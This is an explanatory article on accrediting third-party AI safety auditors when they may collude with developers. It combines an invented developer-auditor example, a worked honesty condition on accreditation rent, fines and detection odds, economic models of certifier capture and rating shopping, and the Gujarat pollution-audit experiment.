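# Accrediting Third-Party AI Safety Auditors When Auditors May Collude With Developers

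## What does it mean to accredit an AI safety auditor?

An AI safety auditor is an outside organisation that examines a company developing AI systems (the developer) and reports whether the developer meets a stated safety standard. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor is fit to do this work. A government regulator can accredit auditors itself or rely on another body to do so. Legislators also call accreditation licensing or designation. US laws and bills call an accredited auditor an independent verification organization (IVO).

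Accreditation rests on a chain of reliance. People who use an AI system, or who could be harmed by someone else's use of it, cannot inspect it, so they rely on a regulator. The regulator seldom has the staff to inspect every system, so it relies on the auditors it has accredited. The auditors depend on the developer for evidence. Unless a law provides otherwise, the developer decides whether they may see the model's inner workings, the training records or the minutes of safety meetings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the most capable systems, that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The developer often pays the auditor too, so the auditor depends on it for income as well as evidence.

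### From audit to revocation

Larkfield is an invented developer that has trained a large language model, and Brook is an invented auditor. Larkfield claims that its model gives no useful help to anyone trying to build a biological weapon, and that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

An audit is the examination in which Brook's staff test the model, read internal records, interview engineers and compare what they find with a standard. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two activities within this work. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power Larkfield used in training, and evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

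In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) survey audit systems and explain the conventional distinction between first-, second- and third-party audits. An audit by Larkfield's own safety team would be first-party. If a hospital buying the model checked it against the purchase contract, that audit would be second-party. Brook's audit is third-party because Brook is at least ostensibly independent. Raji and colleagues note that usage is unsettled: some people would not call Brook's audit "external" oversight if Larkfield pays for it.

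If Brook is satisfied, it issues a certificate, a formal statement that Larkfield meets the standard. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, follows the international vocabulary (ISO/IEC 17000:2020) in saying that a statement of conformity conveys assurance that a product fulfils the requirements, but does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate can also go out of date, for example if Larkfield retrains the model a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions stop holding. A certificate is false if an auditor gives it, for whatever reason, to a developer that does not meet the standard.

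Registration and accreditation both concern Brook rather than Larkfield, and outsiders easily confuse them. To register, Brook adds its name to an official list, perhaps with an address and a fee, and the regulator does little or nothing to test its competence. To become accredited, Brook must first show that it deserves to be believed. The same international vocabulary, as given in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, defines accreditation as a formal demonstration of an assessor's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific tasks, so a regulator could find Brook competent to test for biological misuse but unfit to judge information security. Brook can also hold a valid accreditation and still issue a certificate that is wrong about Larkfield.

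Revocation is the withdrawal of accreditation. A regulator can also suspend accreditation or attach conditions to it, such as a ban on certain kinds of audit. If Brook's accreditation is revoked, it loses its accreditation rent, the extra yearly profit it earns from being accredited. The strength of the threat of revocation depends on this rent and on the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers a given false certificate and traces it to Brook. One way to raise that chance is a back-check, a second, independent test of something Brook has already assessed.

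### Who accredits the accreditor?

Most accreditation is in fields other than AI. A kettle manufacturer, for example, may pay a certification body to test its kettles against a safety standard, and a national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent to run those tests. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits product certifiers against the international standard ISO/IEC 17065, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*. The board is a wholly owned subsidiary of ANSI, the American National Standards Institute.

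European law is stricter about the number of accreditors. *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, or to use another state's where having its own makes no economic sense. Under the regulation as adopted, a certifier may apply to a foreign accreditor only in limited cases, for instance where its own country's accreditor does not cover the relevant activity. Certifiers therefore cannot ordinarily shop around for a lenient accreditor, although the kettle maker can still shop around among certifiers.

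Under the regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex (2021), national accreditation bodies assess one another in a process called peer evaluation. National authorities must recognise certificates from bodies accredited by an accreditor that has passed this evaluation, according to European Accreditation, the association that runs the evaluations in Europe. At the global level, IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2025) describes how one body, registered in New Zealand, replaced the International Accreditation Forum and its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026. The new body also relies on peer evaluation, under a standard for accreditors called ISO/IEC 17011.

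So the chain ends with peers who assess one another, none of whom need ever have tested a kettle. This is less worrying when the tests are settled and owners soon notice a faulty product. An accreditor of AI auditors could rely on neither condition. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for assessing frontier AI as nascent, and an accreditor can hardly confirm that Brook applies a method consistently before anyone has agreed on the method.

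### Why governments delegate

A regulator could avoid much of this by sending its own inspectors to Larkfield. The usual objection is that governments lack the expertise. Hadfield and Freedman observe in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that the people who understand the technology best are overwhelmingly those who build and sell it, and governments struggle to match what they can earn elsewhere. Raji and colleagues note that a 2022 US bill on algorithmic accountability called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to address the shortage. Another objection is that developers change their systems faster than legislatures and agencies can rewrite rules.

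Confidentiality is another argument for private auditors. Clark and Hadfield (2020) argue in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that companies fear what a government might do with their data, whereas private firms can share data under contracts that limit its use. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in a single institution. Many of them have a stake in this question because they work for organisations that assess AI developers or promote such assessment. But they also report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Public inspectors can evidently do some of this work, though it is much less certain that they can do it for every important model every few months.

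Delegation adds a party that can be bought or can fail, and the government must still understand the subject, because someone must judge whether Brook's audits are any good. Hadfield and Clark (2023) concede in *Regulatory Markets*, which updates the earlier proposal and appeared in a law journal in 2026, that governments would still have to recruit technical experts and pay for robust oversight, and that no such scheme can supply the political will to regulate. Whether the benefits of delegation outweigh these drawbacks remains in dispute.

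### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when he and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield released their proposal as a preprint in December 2019. He later co-founded Anthropic, another developer that such a scheme would cover. They started from an imbalance in investment. Companies were putting large amounts of money and many engineers into AI, while public bodies with small budgets and few technical staff still designed regulation. They wanted to create a market in which people could make money by inventing better ways to regulate.

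The proposal involves governments, private regulators, and the regulated companies, called "targets". A government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number (a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle (public confidence in road safety). It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Each target must hire a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and may switch. The government audits the regulators and can suspend, revoke or place conditions on the licence of any that fall short.

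A private regulator in this sense has more power than an auditor like Brook. It writes its own requirements, may collect fines with the government's authorisation, and might alter the algorithms in a client's cars, whereas Brook only compares Larkfield with a standard. Both are licensed and depend on clients, so the proposal is still relevant to auditing.

The later version works through an example close to Larkfield's case, the risk that someone uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon. In this example, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group decides which companies get a licence. It starts from the general principle that a company's work should warrant "high confidence" that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attempts to extract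 help with biological weapons, and it works out what that requires by repeatedly evaluating the licensees.

Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the licence holds quality fixed. A government can compare car crashes among different private regulators' clients, but it has no such count for biological attacks that a model might one day assist. Where it cannot measure the outcome, it can hardly tell a cheap regulator from a lax one. Clark and Hadfield warn, "Without strong oversight, private regulators may only 'compete' by lowering their standards." They want developers to be free to switch regulators in order to reward innovation, but this freedom also permits audit shopping, in which a developer looks for the auditor most likely to pass it.

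They also doubted that competition would always appear. If only two or three developers build a given kind of AI, they could not sustain several private regulators with several clients each. Their nearest precedent gave mixed results. Under a 2007 statute, a public board in England and Wales approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and there were nine such bodies when Clark and Hadfield wrote. But a solicitor who wanted a different regulator usually had to qualify for a different profession, so few switched, and the regulators changed little.

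### The forms collusion takes

An auditor colludes with a developer when it treats the developer favourably in return for a benefit. In the crudest case, Larkfield pays Brook, or one of Brook's employees, to change a test result. Perhaps more often, Brook would resolve a doubtful finding in Larkfield's favour without anyone proposing it, because Brook knows that Larkfield will choose an auditor again next year. Hadfield and Clark describe private regulators that "skimp on performance to win the business of targets", and Raji and colleagues likewise argue that auditors are compromised by the audited company's power to select, pay or employ them.

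Larkfield could provide the benefit outside the audit fee. It might hint to Brook that a consulting contract worth several times the fee will be available after the audit. It might also offer continued access to its models, which an auditor needs to stay in business. Brundage and colleagues report that today's evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

Some benefits go to individuals, and Brook's managers may never learn of them. An evaluator has a reason to be agreeable if they hope for a job at Larkfield, or if they used to work there and still own shares. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such conflicts of interest as probable in any system of private oversight, since overseers would have to draw some of their expertise from people in the industry, and these people may well have a financial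 interest in one or more developers.

Suppressed findings are harder to classify. Brook may do thorough work and write an accurate report, but Larkfield may then withhold it under a nondisclosure agreement and publish only the flattering parts. Raji and colleagues cite the consulting company ORCAA's audit for HireVue, a maker of hiring software, as a case in which the client's control over publication led to conflicting accounts of the results. An auditor is colluding if it agrees to stay silent to get the next contract, but not if it protests.

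### Error and deception

An auditor can also issue a false certificate through honest error. Brook's testers might try a thousand ways of getting past the model's safeguards and miss the one that works. The remedy is better methods or better staff.

Even if Brook is competent and honest, Larkfield might deceive it by supplying a more heavily guarded version of the model than the one it sells, or by leaving an awkward incident out of the records. Clark and Hadfield cite the precedent of carmakers whose software detected an emissions test and adjusted the engine to pass it. Auditors need deeper access to guard against this. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. They judge the upper two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out material deception by the developer.

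An accreditation system has to account for deception by developers, honest mistakes by auditors, and collusion between the two. If a regulator revokes Brook's accreditation every time a developer fools Brook, it will drive careful auditors out of the market. But if it accepts every claim of error, it will protect colluding auditors, who have every reason to make the same claim. The hardest case falls between error and collusion, where Brook suspects that certain log files would be awkward for Larkfield and does not ask for them.

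## When does an auditor gain by passing an unsafe developer?

Suppose Brook finishes its audit and finds that Larkfield falls short of the standard. If Brook reports this, Larkfield gets no certificate and has to delay its model. If Brook certifies Larkfield anyway, Brook receives some benefit in return. A self-interested auditor would weigh that benefit against what it could lose if someone discovered the false certification.

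### The honesty condition

Let R be Brook's yearly accreditation rent. While Brook stays accredited, it can expect to earn R next year, the year after that, and so on. Money that arrives later is worth less to Brook today, and economists express this with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, Brook values a dollar due in one year at 90 cents and a dollar due in two years at 81 cents. The whole stream of future rent is then worth

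δR + δ²R + δ³R + … = δR/(1 − δ)

and Brook loses all of it if the regulator revokes its accreditation.

A false certificate brings Brook a one-time benefit, B, and the detection probability is q. On detection, the regulator fines Brook an amount F and revokes its accreditation. Brook's expected loss is q multiplied by the sum of the fine and the future rent, so Brook does at least as well by staying honest if

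B ≤ q × (F + δR/(1 − δ)).

With a rent of $2m a year, a discount factor of 0.9 and a fine of $5m, discovery would cost Brook $23m, of which $18m is the value of future rent. If half of false certificates come to light (q = 0.5), Brook refuses any benefit up to $11.5m. If only one in fifty does (q = 0.02), Brook refuses only up to $0.46m. The table gives the largest benefit Brook would refuse at other rents, with the same fine and discount factor.

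| Yearly rent | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $2.5m | $0.5m | $0.1m |
| $1m | $7m | $1.4m | $0.28m |
| $2m | $11.5m | $2.3m | $0.46m |
| $10m | $47.5m | $9.5m | $1.9m |

A regulator can hardly make up for a low detection probability with heavier penalties. To make Brook refuse $11.5m when q is 0.02, the regulator would have to raise the fine to $557m or the rent to about $63m a year. Such a fine would bankrupt a firm of Brook's size, and raising a fine beyond the value of everything a firm owns does not deter it further. The higher rent is possible in principle, but developers would have to pay for it in fees.

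### What an earlier release is worth

Suppose Larkfield expects its new model to earn $1m a day in profit. The $0.46m that would sway Brook at the low detection probability is then about eleven hours of profit, and the $11.5m that would sway it if half of all false certificates came to light is eleven and a half days. If an honest report would delay the release for three months while engineers repaired the safeguards, Larkfield would lose about $90m. It could offer Brook several times the $11.5m and still lose less than it would from the delay.

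Some of the money Larkfield spent would not benefit Brook. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, represents this loss with a fraction λ, so that a bribe of b is worth only λb to the certifier. He puts λ below 1 for Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that falsely certified the accounts of the energy company Enron, because Andersen was allegedly rewarded with lucrative extra business instead of cash. If Larkfield had to buy $10 of consulting it did not need for every $1 that Brook gained, swaying Brook at the low detection probability would cost $4.6m, which is still less than five days of profit.

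Larkfield may also face prosecution if the collusion comes to light, and a disaster involving its model could cost it far more than a three-month delay would. These risks reduce what it would offer. Like the threat to Brook, they depend on someone discovering the problem, so they are weakest in the same circumstances.

### What the condition leaves out

The calculation covers a single false certificate. If Larkfield made the same offer every year, and each false certificate was discovered either at once or never, the limit would be the same. But Brook may have several clients, and it can lose its accreditation only once. Suppose five developers all want false certificates in the same year, each with an independent one-in-two chance of discovery and a separate $5m fine. Brook's expected loss is then about $30m, so $6m from each developer would cover it, compared with $11.5m if only one developer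 wanted a false certificate. Slow discovery has a similar effect. If an old false certificate may still be discovered, the auditor already expects to lose some of its future rent, so a second one puts less at risk.

The calculation also assumes that discovery always leads to revocation. If the regulator revoked accreditation after only one discovery in four, Brook's expected loss of future rent on discovery would fall from $18m to $4.5m, and at q = 0.5 Brook would accept any offer above $4.75m.

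The auditor is also patient. With a discount factor of 0.7, the limit at q = 0.5 is about $4.8m. A patient firm might still have impatient staff. For example, an evaluator who hopes to work for Larkfield next year will bear little of Brook's loss.

Many real auditors would refuse a bribe whatever the odds of being caught, but the regulator cannot tell which ones. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, study an employer in this position. To deter collusion, the employer must reward every auditor for refusing bribes, including the honest ones who would have refused anyway. Allowing collusion avoids that expense, but dishonest auditors then weaken the deterrent against misconduct. An employer worried about padded expenses might reasonably tolerate a little collusion. The case for paying the honest auditors too is much stronger when a certificate is meant to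 keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

### Supervisors who side with the supervised

The honesty condition treats the detection probability as given. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper; published version 1986) explains what happens when the person in charge has no independent source of information. His model has a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who observes the agent and reports to the principal. In his main example, a worker makes pieces, some faulty. The principal has to pay on delivery, before the faults show, so he hires an engineer to inspect a sample.

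If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, he can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which removes any reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay according to the number of faults the engineer reports. If they can hide payments from him, the engineer and the worker do better by understating the faults and sharing the extra pay. In this example, the principal cannot get any information from the engineer, however much he pays, so he would not hire one.

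Tirole points out that the failure is total only because the principal never observes anything else related to quality. If he did, he could tie the engineer's pay to it and give the engineer a reason to be strict. The assumption that nothing else is observed matters most for AI. If a regulator knows nothing about Larkfield's safety beyond what Brook reports, q is zero, and Brook has nothing to fear however large the fine or the rent. Tirole also expects hidden transfers to be mostly non-monetary and argues that long relationships help the parties keep such bargains. Both points fit an auditor that returns to the same developer every year.

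Tirole's engineer inspects the pieces and then lies about them. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend his model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop looking. Brook would do this if it left Larkfield's awkward log files unopened in return for more work. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to yield information cheaply. An AI regulator probably cannot count on that, since a search for dangerous abilities can take weeks of expert work and still find nothing. The regulator would also struggle to prove collusion, because Brook's audit report might contain no false statement.

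Harsher penalties for unsafe developers can increase what an auditor gains by passing them. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use an auditor's report to decide how to treat a manager who knows more about the firm than they do. Because the audit is imperfect, the manager and the auditor can collude. The auditor is useful only if it has good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But the more severe the punishment, the larger the bribe the manager may offer to avoid it, and the more the shareholders must spend to prevent collusion. Kofman and Lawarree conclude that maximum deterrence is undesirable even if there is no upper limit on punishment.

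Suppose a legislature raises the penalty for failing an audit from $5m to $50m. Larkfield would then pay up to $45m more for a pass. Brook's certificates would become less reliable unless its rent, its fine or the probability of detection also rose. A penalty on Larkfield for the collusion itself has the opposite effect, because Larkfield can avoid it by not offering the bribe.

In the same article, Kofman and Lawarree assume that internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money but never collude. Their conclusions about external auditors depend on the assumption that they never collude, which is questionable for AI. Brook is external to Larkfield in the ordinary sense, but it counts as an internal auditor in their model because Larkfield can reward it. An external auditor in their sense would need the expertise to assess a frontier model and could have no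 prospect of money, access or jobs from the company that built it. A regulator's own inspectors might qualify if they did not hope to work for a developer later.

### How high fees keep a certifier honest

An auditor's rent comes mainly from its fees. Strausz calculates how high fees must be for reputation alone to keep a certifier honest. In his model, a series of producers each sell one item, whose quality, from 0 to 1, is at first known only to the producer. Buyers will pay exactly what they believe the quality to be. The certifier charges a fee p for an honest test, which costs it c. Before testing, it may offer the producer a top rating of 1 in return for a bribe. The producer can accept, insist on an honest test or sell the item uncertified. Buyers discover the true quality after use and never again trust a certifier that has deceived them.

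Certification is worth the fee only to producers whose quality is at least 2p. The rest sell uncertified items, whose average quality is p, so buyers pay p for them. The certifier's expected profit from honest work is therefore (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period. A low-quality producer could sell at 1 with the top rating and at p without it, so it would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. Strausz's condition for an honest certifier can then be written as

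λ(1 − p) ≤ δ(1 − 2p)(p − c)/(1 − δ).

This is the honesty condition with a detection probability of 1 and no fine. The left side is the bribe's value to the certifier, and the right side is the future profit the certifier would lose.

In this model, a higher fee reduces the bribe, because uncertified items sell for more. It also increases the profit at stake, up to the fee that a profit-maximising monopolist would choose. A certifier that is only just patient enough to stay honest may therefore need a fee above the monopoly level, but this applies to a narrow range of cases. If testing is free and no part of a bribe is wasted, the monopoly fee of 0.25 keeps the certifier honest at any discount factor above about 0.857, and raising the fee to 0.29 lowers that threshold only to about 0.854. A fee close to cost is a bigger concern in practice, because it leaves the certifier with almost no profit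 to lose.

Price competition pushes fees down. When several certifiers share the market, each has less future business to protect, but the bribe from any one producer is as large as before. Strausz finds that a single certifier ends up serving the whole market, at the lowest fee that keeps it honest. If Brook lost half its rent to a rival, the largest benefit it would refuse at q = 0.5 would fall from $11.5m to $7m. If competition removed the rent entirely, only the fine would deter Brook, and the limit would be $2.5m.

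Strausz uses similar reasoning to explain why outside certifiers exist. A producer could build a reputation by describing its own goods truthfully, but it sells only occasionally, whereas a certifier has future business from many producers. If testing is free and bribes lose none of their value, a certifier has the advantage only when there are at least three producers. Frontier AI may not have many more developers than that. The argument also requires that the certifier collect at most one bribe before buyers learn the truth, but an auditor of AI systems whose failures surface slowly could collect several.

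The assumption that buyers discover every false certificate is questionable for AI. Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection would need a more complicated theory. In the simple condition, if the detection probability is 0.02, the future profit at stake must be fifty times as large to have the same effect as with certain detection.

He also argues, unusually, that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated accounting from consulting in the United States after the Enron scandal, could make collusion more tempting by removing some of an honest accountant's future profit. Whether he is right depends on how clients award consulting work. If all clients would stop hiring an accountant after a scandal, consulting fees give the accountant more to lose by colluding. But a client could also use consulting work to bribe the accountant for a favourable audit.

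Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can also reduce the threat of bribery by publishing less precise information, which limits the bribes producers can offer but may lower the certifier's profit. A bare pass doesn't distinguish barely adequate producers from excellent ones, so it is worth less to a bad producer than a top score. This would help little if the law required a pass before release, because Larkfield would then be paying for permission to sell its model, which is worth the same however vague the certificate is.

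### Shopping among honest auditors

Competition can produce false certificates even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing Larkfield, and the auditors err independently. If Larkfield can try several auditors and show the regulator only a favourable result, its chance of getting a pass rises to 36 percent with two auditors and 67 percent with five.

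Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, study this behaviour among credit rating agencies, which assess the risk that an investment will default. In their model, each agency announces a fee, receives an imperfect signal of whether the investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating. The company selling the investment, called the issuer, sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, while others, termed trusting, take published ratings at face value.

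An issuer never pays for a bad rating, so an agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. Bolton and colleagues find that the agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee is larger than the loss it expects from a damaged reputation. They also find that two agencies serve the market less well than one over a wide range of conditions. Two independent ratings could give investors more information, but the issuer can choose to buy only the better one and take advantage of trusting investors. The basic model takes the loss from a damaged reputation as given. In a two-period version where this loss arises within the model, one agency always serves the market better than two.

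Agencies in the model are also more generous to large or repeat customers. They are more generous during booms too, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. Every frontier AI developer is likely to be a large repeat customer for its auditor.

The assumption about trusting investors matters most for AI. A sophisticated investor who suspects a rating can offer less for the investment. If a law accepts a certificate from any accredited auditor, the regulator has to act like a trusting investor even when its staff doubt the certificate. People harmed by someone else's use of Larkfield's model never had the chance to act on doubts about the certificate.

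Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see a rating, which removes the agency's reason to inflate it. They also recommend that agencies disclose every rating an issuer requests, which addresses open shopping for ratings. They warn that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into accuracy, so someone would have to oversee its methods.

Competition between rating agencies also has advantages. In their model, a second good rating adds less to an investment's price than the first, so each of two agencies can charge less than a single agency could and gains less by inflating its ratings. But each probably has less future business to lose, which strengthens the incentive to inflate. They also note that if the only agency is caught lying, investors have nowhere else to turn.

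A regulator with only one accredited AI auditor would have the same difficulty, because revoking that auditor's accreditation would stop all audits. If the regulator revoked after only one discovery in four, the auditor would refuse bribes of no more than $4.75m at q = 0.5. Two auditors who split the rent equally, and who would lose accreditation after any discovery, would each refuse bribes of up to $7m. The sole auditor would refuse larger bribes than that only if the regulator would revoke its accreditation after more than half of discoveries. Strausz's case for a single certifier therefore depends on the threat of revocation, which is hardest to carry out when there is only one certifier.

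### When reputation fails

Rating agencies told their critics that lax ratings would be too dangerous to their reputation. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests this argument with a model of a single agency that deals repeatedly with investors and earns part of its income from rating complex products. It finds that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from other work. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency always has some chance of being too lax, and it is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough. Bolton and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which the agency reports accurately until investors trust it, then profits from that trust by selling inflated ratings.

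An AI auditor's incentive to pass an unsafe developer depends on how much of its income comes from ratings that outsiders find hard to check. An auditor that works only on frontier models gets all its income from such ratings. A large accounting or engineering firm has other business to protect, but this deters it only if a scandal over an AI audit would drive those clients away, and it could shield that business by auditing AI through a subsidiary with a different name. Because of the cycle, a regulator should also be careful about relaxing its back-checks on auditors with long clean records, since they have the most trust to exploit.

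The value of a good reputation also changes over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that this value depends on fee income, default rates and competition for analysts, among other things. A race between developers could raise the value of an early release and make it easier for Brook's evaluators to find jobs at Larkfield. The temptation to pass an unsafe developer would then grow, while Brook's staff would care less about its future. A rent that is large enough to prevent this in a quiet year might be too small during a race.

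Cole and Cooley, two economists who have also studied credit ratings, call much of the regulatory concern about issuers paying for ratings "a distraction". The honesty condition partly supports their view. If q and R are high enough, Brook will stay honest even though Larkfield pays it. If q is close to zero, Brook might collude for a consulting contract even if someone else paid for the audit. For values in between, who pays matters more, because it affects how easily Larkfield can reward Brook.

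Elamin argues in *Believe only what you see* that rating agencies did well with ordinary bonds and badly with structured finance, which packages many loans into new securities, because bond ratings were easier to verify. In his model, if nobody can verify a rating, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows. But any chance of verification, however small, makes full honesty possible if the agency is patient enough.

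That last requirement can be very hard to meet. With its rent and fine unchanged, Brook would need a discount factor of about 0.9965 to refuse $11.5m at q = 0.02, meaning it valued a dollar due next year at more than 99.6 cents today. A firm that could earn 5 percent interest would value that dollar at about 95 cents.

Piccolo and Shapiro (2022) show in *Credit Ratings and Market Information* that when credit risk is traded after a rating, the price reveals what traders know. This makes the rating agency's errors more visible and gives it a stronger reason to be accurate. Nobody trades the risk that Larkfield's safeguards will fail, so the regulator would need another source of evidence about Brook's work.

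## What happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor?

In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses the auditor and pays its fee. To test whether this distorts the reports, researchers need a change in who chooses or pays the auditor and a separate measurement of what the auditor was supposed to report. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had both. Studies of Italian towns, car inspections in New York and credit ratings cover far more audits, but their evidence about honesty is less direct.

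### An experiment with pollution auditors

Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996, under a scheme introduced by the state's High Court. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a yearly report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), already had many features of a strict accreditation system. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

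In practice, the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. The detection probability in the honesty condition was therefore close to zero, and auditors had little reason to fear decertification. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported.

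The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, in Gujarat. A random draw put 233 of them under a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the usual one. Plants in the reformed group did not choose or pay their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, and each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund that the researchers had raised. This fee covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin.

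Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' plant readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy. In the second, they tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

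### How the researchers identified false readings

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. Nobody had told those plants' auditors that this might happen, and the results affected neither their pay nor their standing with the regulator. Duflo and colleagues could then judge the usual system using 566 pairs of readings, each for one pollutant at one plant.

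The method is clearest in the readings for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the usual system reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit and that 73 percent of all plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found 59 percent of the plants above the limit and only 19 percent in that range.

A single mismatch between an audit and a back-check would prove little, because emissions vary from day to day and plants knew the audit date in advance, so they could run their filters harder that day. But the auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, and the back-check readings did not. If plants had been aiming for that point to spend as little as possible on pollution control, both sets of readings should have clustered there. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the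 auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors saved money by writing down a figure just below the limit, even for clean plants, instead of taking a sample.

Across all pollutants, 56 percent of back-check readings met the relevant standard. The auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely to meet it.

### How the reports and the plants changed

The reform cut that 29-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Auditors had also been understating average pollution levels, and the reform reduced that understatement by nearly 70 percent. Some false reporting continued, as the readings for airborne particles show.

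| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings | 19% | 14% |

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked at a reformed plant. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore cannot explain the result. A stricter version of this comparison, which subtracts the back-check from each reading, uses far fewer observations and is not statistically significant. A firm's honesty at one plant told the regulator little about its honesty at another, which is a problem for any accreditor that hopes to screen out dishonest firms.

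About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

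The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, probably because an honest audit report changed a plant's behaviour only if the plant expected the regulator to penalise it. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent.

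Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the cost figure covers only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed. Every reformed plant had randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks from the start, and the bonus for accuracy applied at all of them in the second year. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

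The researchers argue that the parts depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings, or return part of the fee to the plant. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business, weakening the effect of the back-checks. And if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason not to sample. This is plausible, but it is a theoretical argument, not a finding of the experiment.

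Some evidence suggests that the bonus and the back-checks each mattered. The pollution levels that auditors reported at reformed plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but there was no similar jump at the other plants. During the final season, auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants if a college had recently back-checked one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

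The higher fee alone probably achieved little. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the usual price, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it. On average, an honest auditor in the reformed system earned slightly less than a dishonest one in the usual system. The accreditation rent was small, and the experiment was due to end after two years. Reports still became much more accurate, which suggests that a modest rent can greatly improve accuracy if the regulator checks a fifth of the work. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern from Buenos Aires, where Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing only when audits were reasonably likely.

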